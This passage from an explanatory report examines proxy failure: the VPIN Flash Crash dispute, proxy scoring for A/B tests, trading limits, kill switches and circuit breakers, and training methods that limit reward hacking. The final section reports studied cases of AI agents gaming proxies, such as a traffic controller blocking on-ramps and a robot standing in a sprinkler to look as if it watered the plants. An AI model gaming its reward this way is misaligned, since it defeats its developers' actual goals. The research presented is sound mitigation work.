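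In 2011, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara wrote that VPIN had reached its highest level in the E-mini's history by 2:30 p.m. on 6 May 2010, two minutes before the large sell order began. They proposed a tradable contract based on VPIN so that market makers could manage their risk, and gave as an example a rule that would halt trading when VPIN entered its top 10%.

Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from every E-mini trade between January 2008 and July 2010. Just before the crash, the original version stood at about 0.53. That was high, but it had been higher on 26 earlier days, or about one trading day in 23. An alarm set at that level would therefore have gone off falsely on 26 days before the crash. The original version reached its record only after the crash. The bulk-volume version had been higher than its own pre-crash level on 49 earlier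 days.

Andersen and Bondarenko also found that faster trading raises VPIN by itself. In their example, a block of 1,000 contracts takes six minutes to trade, with 500 traded in each half. The price doesn't fall in the first three minutes and falls overall in the last three, so the imbalance is zero. If the same trades happen six times faster, they fit within one minute. The price ends that minute lower, so all 1,000 contracts count as sales and the imbalance is 1. They note that trading this fast is typical of turbulent markets, including the Flash Crash.

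If VPIN rises mainly because trading speeds up, that is a serious weakness in a detector, because VPIN is then largely another measure of volume, the signal that had misled the selling program. When Andersen and Bondarenko classified trades in blocks of fixed size instead of by the minute, VPIN's relationship with volatility changed direction.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied that the findings were incorrect and accused their critics of attacking "a methodology we do not advocate" and "conclusions we did not draw". They considered higher readings on isolated earlier days irrelevant, because VPIN had stayed in its top 1% for more than an hour before the crash. They also cited independent research, including work at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Researchers there tried 16,000 versions of the measure on various futures and found that, with suitable settings, a VPIN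 in its top 1% preceded above-average volatility in 93% of cases.

Andersen and Bondarenko answered each point in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013). An hour before the large sell order began, the original version of VPIN was only in the top 5% of its readings, and the bulk-volume version was only in its top 22%. The original version had stayed above that level for at least an hour on 39 earlier days. They added that "top 1%" sounds rarer than it is, because VPIN has about 50 readings a day. The bulk-volume version reached its top 1% on about eight days a year and its top 10% on about 40, which is very often for a rule that halts trading.

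They thought the 93% figure unimpressive because turbulent periods tend to last, so almost any measure of current volatility predicts above-average volatility. As the simplest alternative, they used one day's volatility in the S&P 500 to predict the next day's. Above-average volatility followed about 99% of the days in the top 10% for volatility, and all of those in the top 5%. The comparison is not exact, because the laboratory also studied shorter periods and more kinds of futures, but it shows that 93% means little without a benchmark. Andersen and Bondarenko found that VPIN added nothing to forecasts that already took current volatility into account.

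The two sides also disagree about how to tell purchases from sales. Easley and colleagues argue that classifying individual trades is unreliable in very fast markets. *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2013) tested this by comparing each trade with the best prices on offer at the time, which shows almost perfectly whether the buyer or the seller initiated it. Against this more accurate benchmark, classifying trade by trade got 2.3% of volume wrong, and the one-minute bulk method got 8.3% wrong. The bulk method's errors also grew with volatility, so it was least accurate when a warning would matter most. With the near-perfect classification, the main results for VPIN reversed.

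The critics have the stronger case. Anyone with the trade records can count the days on which VPIN was higher, and Andersen and Bondarenko offered their series to other researchers. VPIN's inventors were right that it was high that afternoon, but at 2 p.m. the VIX, compared with its average over the previous month, was more unusual than the bulk-volume VPIN. One crash is far too few to show that any detector works, especially one that its inventors designed after the event.

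### Scoring proxies before using them

Companies that run many experiments can test a proxy on past experiments before relying on it. In an *A/B test*, a company gives a new feature to a random group of users and compares them with the rest. The company wants to know the feature's long-term effect, but it usually decides after a few days using a proxy such as the number of visits.

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a score for such proxies:

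score = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × D + 0.2 × (1 − F)

C measures how closely the proxy's effects follow the long-term effects across experiments, and is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. D is the share of experiments in which the two effects have the same direction. F, the *fragility rate*, is the share of user groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect.

F is there because an average can hide differences between groups. Suppose a new feature raises viewing time by 10 minutes in one group of users and lowers it by one minute in each of four other groups of the same size. The average rises by 1.2 minutes, although viewing time fell for 80% of users. In Amudala's example, viewing time predicts loyalty among new users but is a sign of fatigue among heavy ones. A system that acted on the average would keep promoting what drives the heavy users away.

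PROXIMA's test used two public datasets. One has about 14 million records from an online advertising trial, which Amudala split at random into 50 simulated experiments. The other covers 7,176 users of a short-video service and supplied 30 more simulated experiments. In both datasets, the best proxies were measures of early activity.

| | Advertising | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the best proxy | 0.80 | 0.62 |
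| Same direction as the long-term effect | 100% | 97% |
| Fragility rate | 13% | 68% |

On the video service, then, the proxy was almost always right about users as a whole while pointing the other way in most groups.

The high agreement is weak evidence that the proxy works, because the long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video ones. A company that launched every feature without looking at any data would have done just as well. The proxy was wrong in the only experiment where the right decision was not to launch. With only one such case, the test provides almost no evidence on whether a proxy can catch a harmful change. The 50 advertising experiments are also random pieces of one trial with one treatment, so they differ from each other mainly by chance.

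The fragility rate is hard to interpret too, because it compares each group's proxy with the long-term effect for everyone. If a feature reduces both viewing time and loyalty among heavy users, viewing time is a good proxy for that group, but it counts as a failure if loyalty rises overall. The 68% may therefore show that the feature affected groups differently, rather than that the proxy was wrong about them. Noise in the results for small groups also adds to the count, and Amudala did not correct for it.

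On both datasets, simply choosing the proxy with the highest correlation led to the same decisions as the full score. The breakdown by group is probably the more useful part because it shows a company which groups to check, but only if the company then measures the long-term effect in those groups.

Real experiments provide better evidence. Amudala cites a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, which used 14 days of data to predict outcomes at 63 days. The predictions were consistent with the outcomes 95% of the time, but those that favoured a launch were right only 79% of the time.

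All these scores describe how a proxy behaved before anyone had a reason to push it up. Amudala warns that Goodhart's law applies even to the best-scoring proxy, and recommends repeating the test and still measuring long-term outcomes from time to time.

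## Do limits, pauses and shut-offs contain the damage?

An alarm prevents damage only if someone or something then stops the action. A designer can also limit the action in advance, without knowing whether the signal will fail. A heater on a two-hour timer switches off even if nobody notices that its sensor is in a draught. The room may still get too hot, but the timer limits the waste. Financial regulators have developed many such measures, from checks on a single order to a halt of all trading.

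### Limits on each order

The SEC published its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule covers brokers that can send orders to an exchange. Their systems must reject an order if its price or size is outside appropriate limits or if it looks like a duplicate (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011). Each broker chooses its own limits, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. The *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, treats the rule as still in force.

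RTS 6, a European Union regulation on algorithmic trading, has applied since January 2018. It requires limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. After a trading strategy has executed automatically a set number of times, it must also stop until a designated employee restarts it.

A limit on the number of trades per customer order would have stopped Knight Capital's router, but a size limit alone would not have, because none of its 4 million trades had to be large. If Knight had allowed 100 trades for each order, its 212 orders could have produced at most 21,200 trades, about as many as the router actually made in 14 seconds.

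A cap on speed breaks a feedback loop in another way. Once the system reaches the cap, a higher signal can't make it act faster, so the loop gain is zero for as long as the cap applies. However, the system keeps acting at its maximum rate.

FINRA lists common ways such limits fail. Some brokers set them too loosely for their business, or ignored how much the market could absorb and how long new orders would take to arrive. Others left some types of order out of their price checks, as Knight had done with orders for the opening auction. FINRA recommends tracking the combined price effect of the small orders that make up a large one, since each may look harmless on its own.

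### Limits on the running total

The market access rule also requires brokers to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit. Such a limit is particularly useful when a signal is stuck, because it applies to what the system has done and doesn't depend on the signal. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If Knight had connected its $2 million account limit to the router, trading would have stopped in about a second.

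A limit has to cover everything the system can do. If four programs each have a $5 million limit and nobody adds up their positions, the real limit is $20 million. FINRA found firms that relied on separate controls like this. It also found firms without adequate procedures for raising limits during the day or for making sure temporary increases ended.

A credit limit protects the broker more than the market. The seller of 6 May 2010 had enough money under management to cover its order, so a credit check would probably have let all 75,000 contracts through. The market access rule would not have applied anyway, because it covers securities and the E-mini is a future.

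### Shutting a system off

RTS 6 requires firms to have a *kill function*, which can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. Firms must also test new algorithms away from the live market and at first run them within preset limits, such as a limit on the number of securities they trade. Every year, firms must test whether their systems can handle twice the highest message traffic and trading volume of the previous six months.

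A kill function cancels orders but leaves the firm with the positions it already holds. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have had to sell the shares it had bought by then. Switching a system off also requires a safe state to fall back on. An airliner can fly without MCAS, but a trading firm that stops halfway through a hedge may be exposed to a larger loss than before it started.

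An automatic shut-off should use a different reading from the one that drives the action. If a thermostat's sensor is stuck at 19°C, a cut-out that uses the same sensor to switch the heater off at 30°C will never trip. A separate thermal fuse in the heater would still work.

### A seller with a cap and a price limit

The selling program of 2010 had no maximum speed and no minimum price. The table shows how each limit would affect a program that sells 75,000 contracts at 9% of market volume. The speed limit is 1,500 contracts a minute, and the price limit stops sales while the price is more than 2% below its starting level. The market's volumes and prices are invented, but the volumes roughly reproduce the real seller's pace before and after the five-second pause.

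| Minutes | Market volume per minute | Price compared with the start | Sold per minute: 9% rule | With the cap | With the cap and price limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 15,000 | 0 to −1% | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| 9 | 50,000 | −1.5% | 4,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 10–13 | 50,000 | −2.5% to −5.5% | 4,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 14–16 | 75,000 | −4.5% to −2.5% | 6,750 | 1,500 | 0 |
| From 17 | 75,000 | −1% | 6,750 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
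| **Total sold by minute 13** | | | 33,300 | 18,300 | 12,300 |
| **Order complete in minute** | | | 20 | 51 | 58 |

In the four worst minutes, 10 to 13, the unlimited program sells 18,000 contracts, the capped program sells 6,000, and the program with both limits sells none.

A fixed cap and a price limit each cover a weakness of the other. The cap is safe only while the market can absorb the capped amount. At the low point on 6 May 2010, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, so one minute of sales at the cap would have filled all their orders. A price limit without a cap would stop sales in minutes 10 to 16, but the program would then resume at 6,750 a minute.

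The limits also delay the hedge. After 20 minutes the unlimited program has finished, while the program with both limits still has 56,700 contracts to sell, worth about $3.1 billion. In this case the price recovers, so the average sale is about 0.9% below the starting price instead of 2.4%, which saves about $58 million. If the price had stayed below the limit, 62,700 contracts would have remained unsold, and each further fall of 1% would have cost the seller about $34 million that a completed hedge would have offset.

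The example uses the same prices in all three cases. If the program's own sales had helped push the price down, the limits would have made the fall smaller, and the price limit would have applied for less time.

### Price bands and market-wide halts

When many systems act on the same signal, each can stay within its own limits while together they overwhelm the market. US exchanges have two measures that apply to everyone. One, *limit up-limit down*, keeps trades in a share inside a price band. For most large companies, the band normally extends 5% on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, the share can trade only between $38 and $42. If the best waiting orders stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. According to IT Brew, shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from nearly $40 to one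 cent in 2010. A price band would have prevented the trade at one cent.

The band follows the share's average price over the past five minutes, so it stops sudden jumps better than steady slides. If a share loses 1% a minute, that average is only about 2.5% above the current price, so the share never reaches a 5% band. At that pace it could lose about 45% in an hour without triggering a pause.

The SEC approved the price bands as a pilot in 2012 and made them permanent in 2019. The LULD Plan's *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate them, though the people who run the scheme made that assessment. The participating exchanges wrote in a letter to the SEC that the bands had reduced the harm from sudden price moves. The exchanges expected to begin overnight trading on 6 December 2026. The SEC received no comments on a proposal to phase in price bands for those hours, and has approved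 it.

A *circuit breaker* halts activity automatically when a reading passes a set limit. The US market-wide breaker compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% halts all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% limit applies.

The exchanges and the SEC agreed these levels in 2012 because the earlier breaker had not halted trading in the Flash Crash. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, her Senate testimony as head of the SEC, Schapiro (2010) noted that the Dow had fallen 9.16% without triggering it. The Dow was down 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. and reached its low at 2:47. A 7% limit would probably have halted trading between those times, after the large seller had been active for at least ten minutes.

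The measures differ in which routes to escalation they can stop:

| Measure | The action feeds its own signal | The signal is stuck | Many systems share a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each action or its speed | Stops the growth | Slows the damage, or ends it if repeats are limited | Slows each system |
| Limit on the running total | Ends the action at the limit | Ends the action at the limit | Little effect if each system stays below its limit |
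| Automatic shut-off | Works if the trigger uses another reading | Works if the trigger uses another reading | Can remove too many systems at once |
| Pause for the whole market | Gives others time to respond | Only delays the next action | Stops all of them together |

A market-wide pause would not have fixed Knight's router, which would have resumed with the same count missing. Such a pause also needs an operator with authority over all participants. Peter Atanasoff, a marketing executive and former consultant, described to IT Brew a hypothetical in which retailers' AI agents follow a rule to order a year's stock from China. Those agents would buy from suppliers without going through an exchange, so nobody could halt the buying.

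### What happened after the halts

The US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. South Korea halts its main share market for 20 minutes when the KOSPI index has been down at least 8% for one minute. The table compares the four US halts with two of the Korean ones.

| Day | Market | Fall that triggers the halt | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
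| 9 March 2020 | US | 7% | 7.6% |
| 12 March 2020 | US | 7% | 9.5% |
| 16 March 2020 | US | 7% | 12.0% |
| 18 March 2020 | US | 7% | 5.2% |
| 28 July 2026 | South Korea | 8% | 10.8% |
| 6 November 2026 | South Korea | 8% | 6.0% |

On four of the six days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Halts evidently don't stop prices from falling when investors have reasons to sell, and they weren't designed to. A better test is whether trading became more orderly afterwards. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the March 2020 halts had calmed the market without causing harm, and the SEC made the rule permanent the following year. The index didn't reach the 13% limit on any of the four halt days in March 2020, which fits that conclusion. But nobody can know what would have happened on those days without the halts, and the group was judging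 its own industry's rule.

The Korean halt of 6 November 2026 came the morning after the sharp fall in US technology shares. Trading stopped at 9:03, about three minutes after the open, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). During the halt, the KOSPI was 8.55% below its previous close, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). International Business Times' *KOSPI Plunges 6% After Triggering Circuit Breaker* puts the day's low at 8.7%. The index therefore fell hardly any further after the halt, and later recovered nearly a third of the loss. The government also held an emergency meeting that day, so the halt may not have been the only reason the index steadied.

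Other Korean halts ended less well. On 4 March 2026 the exchange stopped trading at 11:19, and the index later fell to 12.65% below its previous close, according to The Korea Herald's *Kospi, Kosdaq tumble for 2nd day on Iran war jitters*. The outcome of a single day, good or bad, is weak evidence about the rule.

China's trading limits are the clearest example of a failure. From the start of 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large companies paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January the index hit both limits. On 7 January it fell 5%, trading paused, and about two minutes after trading resumed the loss reached 7%. The market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The regulator suspended the scheme from the next day and said that its harm had outweighed its benefits.

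The pause and the closure were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who had to sell that day had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The US rule leaves six points between its first two limits and another seven before the market closes. Chinese shares were also so volatile at the time that 5% moves were fairly common.

### Selling before the halt

The Chinese regulator blamed a *magnet effect*, in which traders hurry to sell because they expect a halt, and so help to cause it. Suppose the index is down 6% and trading will end for the day if it falls 7%. A fund that needs cash by the evening has to sell now, even if it expects prices to recover by the afternoon. Each sale brings the limit closer and gives the next fund more reason to hurry, so the prospect of a halt creates a feedback loop, which is what the halt is meant to interrupt.

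*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) showed in a mathematical model that a circuit breaker can make traders sell earlier and can increase price swings. Field evidence is mixed. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho and colleagues, 2003) found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated as they neared their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit, the one that matters in a crash. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no such effect in Spain, where reaching a limit starts a short auction. Traders have less to fear from a limit if they can soon trade again, which suggests that the length of the halt is important.

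The effect is hard to measure because fast-falling prices are more likely to reach a limit anyway. A researcher who looks only at days with a halt will see faster selling before the halt even if no trader was thinking about the limit. The Chinese episode has the same problem, but the market closed unusually fast, two minutes after it reopened.

### A breaker acts on a proxy too

A circuit breaker is meant to stop trading when the market no longer works properly, but it measures changes in price. It can therefore fail to halt a market that isn't working properly, or halt a working market in which the price has fallen sharply because bad news led buyers and sellers to agree on a lower value.

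South Korea's *sidecar* pauses only program trading, for five minutes. On the main market, it starts when KOSPI 200 futures have been up or down 5% for at least a minute. Im (2026), in *Do Korea's sidecars still work?*, counted 49 sidecars on that market by late September 2026, compared with 26 in all of 2008. Im notes that the trigger cannot easily distinguish a real threat to the market from a brief imbalance caused by one large program trade.

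Critics also doubt that the five-minute pause helps when the danger is real. Industry officials cited in Lee (2026), *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, say that shares often kept falling until the full circuit breaker stopped them. The Korea JoongAng Daily editorial *Policy failure is behind roller coaster market* argues that orders pile up during the pause and flood the market afterwards. International Business Times' *KOSPI Crashes 5% Below 4,900 as Samsung, SK Hynix Sink* reports that selling continued after a sidecar on 20 November 2026.

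Given the figures, "often" looks too strong. The exchange ordered its tenth full halt of the year on 6 November, or its eleventh by some outlets' count. At most ten of the 49 sidecars can therefore have ended in a full halt, though sidecars also apply to sharp rises, which never lead to a full halt. The counts show that an emergency measure had become routine, but not whether the pauses prevented anything.

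Supporters of circuit breakers can reply that an unnecessary pause costs far less than failing to pause in a real breakdown. If an unnecessary pause costs a market $1 million and a pause in a real breakdown saves $100 million, pausing is worthwhile even if only one alarm in 50 is real. This argument depends on false alarms staying cheap, and they become more expensive if traders start selling because they expect a pause.

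A better trigger reduces both needless halts and missed ones. The safeguard that stopped the E-mini for five seconds in 2010 took account of the waiting orders, which are closer to the real concern than how far the price has fallen since yesterday. A fall caused by news would not trigger it as long as enough buyers remained. It can still fail to trigger when it should, for example if a trader places false orders to make the market look deep.

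### Many pauses at once

A pause that protects one firm can hurt others. On 6 May 2010, many trading firms withdrew from the market and left sellers short of buyers. Schapiro testified that those firms may have acted properly under the rules of the time.

Exchanges can cause the same problem. In 2010 the New York Stock Exchange switched a share from automatic to slower manual trading after a large price move, so that its market makers could find more buyers. Some observers told the SEC that orders then went to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers. Others thought the slowdown had attracted buyers. SEC chair Mary Schapiro left the dispute open at the time.

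A common pause avoids this because sellers cannot move to another exchange and buyers return at the same moment. But it has to cover everything traders use together. On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, US exchanges paused trading in 471 individual shares and funds a total of 1,278 times under the limit up-limit down rule. Most of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one.

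Arbitrageurs normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning many of those shares had not yet opened or were paused, so arbitrageurs could not tell what the funds were worth or hedge a purchase. Some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Because the price bands follow recent trades, a fund that reopened too low could reach its upper band and pause again on the way back to its proper price. The S&P 500 fell only a little over 5%, so the market-wide breaker, which would have stopped all trading together, did not trigger. The exchanges later changed how they reopen paused securities and how they set the first price bands of the day.

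Regulators can also limit how far firms may withdraw. In November 2010 the SEC approved rules that ban stub quotes by requiring market makers to keep their prices within a set distance of the market price. AWS's planned limit on how much capacity a load balancer may remove is similar. However, a market maker can satisfy the SEC's rules with a very small order, so they are better at preventing absurd prices than at ensuring there are buyers.

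### When a person is fast enough

A person can contain the damage if it grows slowly relative to the time they need to notice the problem, understand it and act. If the action continues at a steady rate, the damage is roughly that rate multiplied by the delay. In a runaway feedback loop, each extra minute of delay adds more damage than the one before. The booksellers' prices rose by 27% a day, so someone who checked them every morning could have corrected them in time. A loop that doubles every minute grows 32-fold while someone thinks for five minutes.

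RTS 6 requires firms to monitor algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds. At Knight's average pace, the router would have made about 7,400 trades in that time. If an employee had taken another minute to stop it, it would have made nearly 89,000 more, and the unwanted positions would have reached about $160 million. At such speeds, people have to set the limits beforehand and let a machine enforce them. They can then take longer to decide whether to restart the system.

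FINRA describes a middle course, the *soft block*, which holds a suspicious order until an employee reviews it. It recommends that firms write down the review steps, record a reason for each release, and have a supervisor check those reasons. Without these checks, the review can easily become a formality. If a system holds 200 orders a day and only one is dangerous, an employee who releases them all without looking will be right 99.5% of the time.

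The person also needs the right information. At Knight, a useful display would have shown each source's total next to its limit and compared the orders leaving the router with the customers' orders entering it. A warning that the two sensors disagreed would have pointed the first 737 MAX crew to the cause, but they also needed to know that MCAS existed and how to disable it.

Finding the cause can take much longer than stopping the action, so the operator needs a way to stop the action before finding the cause. AWS's engineers had one in October 2025, but Knight's technicians did not, and the router kept trading while they tried to correct the software.

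## How can a learning system be made less dependent on its proxy?

Caps, pauses and shut-offs limit what a system can do, whatever its signal shows. Developers of learning systems can also act during training to reduce how much errors in the score affect what the system learns. They can keep the system close to behaviour they already know, optimise less, treat the score as uncertain, or correct the score. All these methods replace some reliance on the proxy with reliance on a trusted reference, a bound on the proxy's error, or new information about the target.

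### A penalty for leaving the reference model

Developers of language models already use one such method routinely. Instead of maximising the reward model's score alone, the training program maximises

average score − λ × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

The average covers the new model's answers to a large set of prompts. The *reference model* is usually the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate good example answers. The KL divergence measures how much more likely the new model is to give its answers than the reference model was, and λ is the number of points subtracted from the score for each nat of divergence. If λ is 0.5 and the new model gives an answer ten times as often as the reference model did, the program takes 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15 points, off that answer's score.

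The method assumes that the reference model behaves acceptably and that the reward model is fairly accurate for answers like the reference model's. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, doubt the second assumption because the answers that people compared generally came from other models. They also point out that the penalty doesn't directly address the reward model's errors, and that developers want the model to move away from the reference wherever they can be confident of an improvement. The penalty is as large for a good change as for a bad one. In the earlier experiment with a gold reward model, it worked no better than stopping training sooner, and it can fail when the reward model makes rare, enormous errors.

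### Proxies that correlate with the target

People usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the target in the behaviour they have in mind. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a definition. They start from a *base policy*, a known way of behaving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward across the situations and actions that policy produces. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

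One test uses a traffic simulator in which the target is short journeys, the proxy is average speed, and the base policy imitates human drivers. In ordinary driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But a program that controlled a few of the cars and maximised average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind the blockage stood still. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation found in their driving did not cover this case.

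Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on what training does to the target:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are measured in standard deviations under the base policy. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², compares how often the trained system does each thing with how often the base policy does it. It is the average of that ratio over everything the trained system does, minus one. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by one standard deviation. If χ² is 2.25, the true reward has risen by at least 0.125 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

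The proxy can't rise by more than √χ² standard deviations. The guarantee is therefore positive only if the system achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum. This fraction is 60% when r is 0.8 and 95% when r is 0.3, so a weakly correlated proxy must rise by nearly the maximum for the guarantee to be positive.

The formula suggests a penalty proportional to √χ², which treats rare behaviour differently from the usual KL penalty. An answer that has become a thousand times more likely contributes 999 to the χ² average but only about 7 to the KL average. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed errors, the KL penalty shrank almost to nothing as the model exploited larger and rarer errors, whereas the χ² divergence would stay at about 100. This penalty would also fail if the errors had an even heavier tail.

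The new penalty compares how often the system and the base policy reach each situation, as well as what they do there. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a program that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for an agent that works through many steps.

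The tests covered traffic, insulin, a chatbot, pandemic restrictions and a toy garden. The pandemic proxy left out political consequences, and the garden proxy gave a robot extra reward for standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato plant look watered. In the chatbot test, a large reward model stood in for the target. The table gives the median true reward of five training runs, and higher is better.

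| Test | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
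| Garden | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five tests, and the χ² penalty improved on the base policy in all five. The χ² penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the insulin test, but only about 11% in the pandemic test. In the chatbot test, its lead was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty. In the traffic test, a version that compared only situations, not actions, barely beat the base policy.

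These figures are for the best penalty strength in each case, and finding that strength requires the true reward. A developer who doesn't have the true reward would have to set the strength from an estimate of r. This is feasible because the base policy's behaviour is ordinary and someone can measure the target on a sample of it. If r is 0.8, a hundred measurements would usually put the estimate within about 0.07 of the true value. However, the guarantee is only relative to the base policy, so a system that copies a bad driver meets it by driving no worse than that driver.

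### Stopping early

A developer can also stop training before performance on the target starts to fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop if the developer knows roughly how wrong the proxy is.

Their argument is geometric. Imagine a walker who wants to get as far as possible in a certain direction but knows only that it lies within 30° of north. As long as she can walk due north, every step is progress. Then she meets a wall and has to follow it. If the wall runs 50° away from north, her path is at most 80° from the direction she wants, so she is still making progress. If the next wall runs 70° away from north, the angle may be as much as 100°, and she may be losing progress even though she is still moving partly north. She should stop once her path bends more than 60° from north, because beyond that angle each step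 takes her less than half as far north as it did at the start.

Training on a proxy resembles this walk. The proxy's direction is north, the target's direction is unknown, and the walls are the limits of what the system can do. If the angle between proxy and target is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its full rate. That threshold is 17% of the full rate for an angle of 10° and 87% for 60°.

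Karwowski and colleagues tested this stopping rule on small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of up to 512 states, with 30,400 combinations of settings. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the combinations without the rule, but never fell with it. However, stopping early lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of environment. Much of that loss had no benefit, because in about four-fifths of the combinations there was no fall to prevent.

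Setting θ too high stops training too soon, and setting it too low can, in the worst case, do as much damage as having no rule. θ is also harder to estimate than the correlation r, because it describes the proxy's error over everything the system could do, including behaviour nobody has observed. If Maier and colleagues are right that nobody can locate the breaking point of a general-purpose model in advance, nobody can supply a tight θ for one either. They conclude that such models still need a limit on optimisation. Developers would then have to choose that limit based on how much risk they accept.

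### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different way to optimise less, the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those people would take. It ranks those actions by expected score and picks at random from the top 10%, or some other fraction q, instead of taking the best.

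Suppose a purchasing program learns from the orders that human clerks place. One order in 1,000 has a hidden flaw that costs the company $1 million and that its score doesn't reflect, so if the program imitates the clerks, the expected loss from these flaws is $1,000 per order. If it instead picks at random from the top-scoring 10% of orders, the expected loss is at most $10,000, because each order becomes at most ten times as likely to be picked. The loss reaches that limit when every flawed order is in the top 10%, where they make up one order in 100. Picking from the top 1% raises the limit to $100,000. A program that always takes the highest-scoring order may pick a flawed one every time and lose $1 million on each.

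Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since picking the best of n answers makes any answer at most n times as likely. With ten answers, the expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of the original model, but with 60,000 the limit is too loose to be useful.

The tenfold limit applies to a single choice. Suppose a harmful plan takes three steps, and clerks take each step 1% of the time, independently. They would complete the plan once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that makes each step ten times as likely would complete it once in a thousand. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions, but only under the assumption that costs are independent.

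The limit also depends on the hidden effects being harmful. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that it fails if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large. If some of the clerks' orders secretly lose $1 million and as many gain $1 million, the average hidden cost is zero and the clerks look safe. But a quantilizer could keep the losing orders and drop the others.

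Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games, using hundreds or thousands of human demonstrations. In one, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, and an ordinary learning program stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. Quantilizers beat the ordinary programs in all three games. In a game with a hopping robot, choosing from the top 1% of demonstrations also worked substantially better than plain imitation of the human players, but in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was pinball, the only game to which the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball result may be partly because the data came from 380 games, so the top 1% was only about four games.

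*Embedded Agency* objects that nobody has said where a trusted distribution comes from or how to estimate its expected harm. It also argues that lowering q is tempting because it seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning.

### Several reward models instead of one

The methods so far take the score as given. Another approach is to estimate how uncertain it is, for example by training several reward models and trusting the score less when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of five models: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last is

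combined score = average − λ × variance

Suppose all five models give a plain answer 3 points. Four of them give an odd answer 2 points, and the fifth, by mistake, gives it 8.

| | Plain answer | Odd answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Lowest score | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Average minus 0.5 × variance | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The average prefers the odd answer, while the two cautious methods don't.

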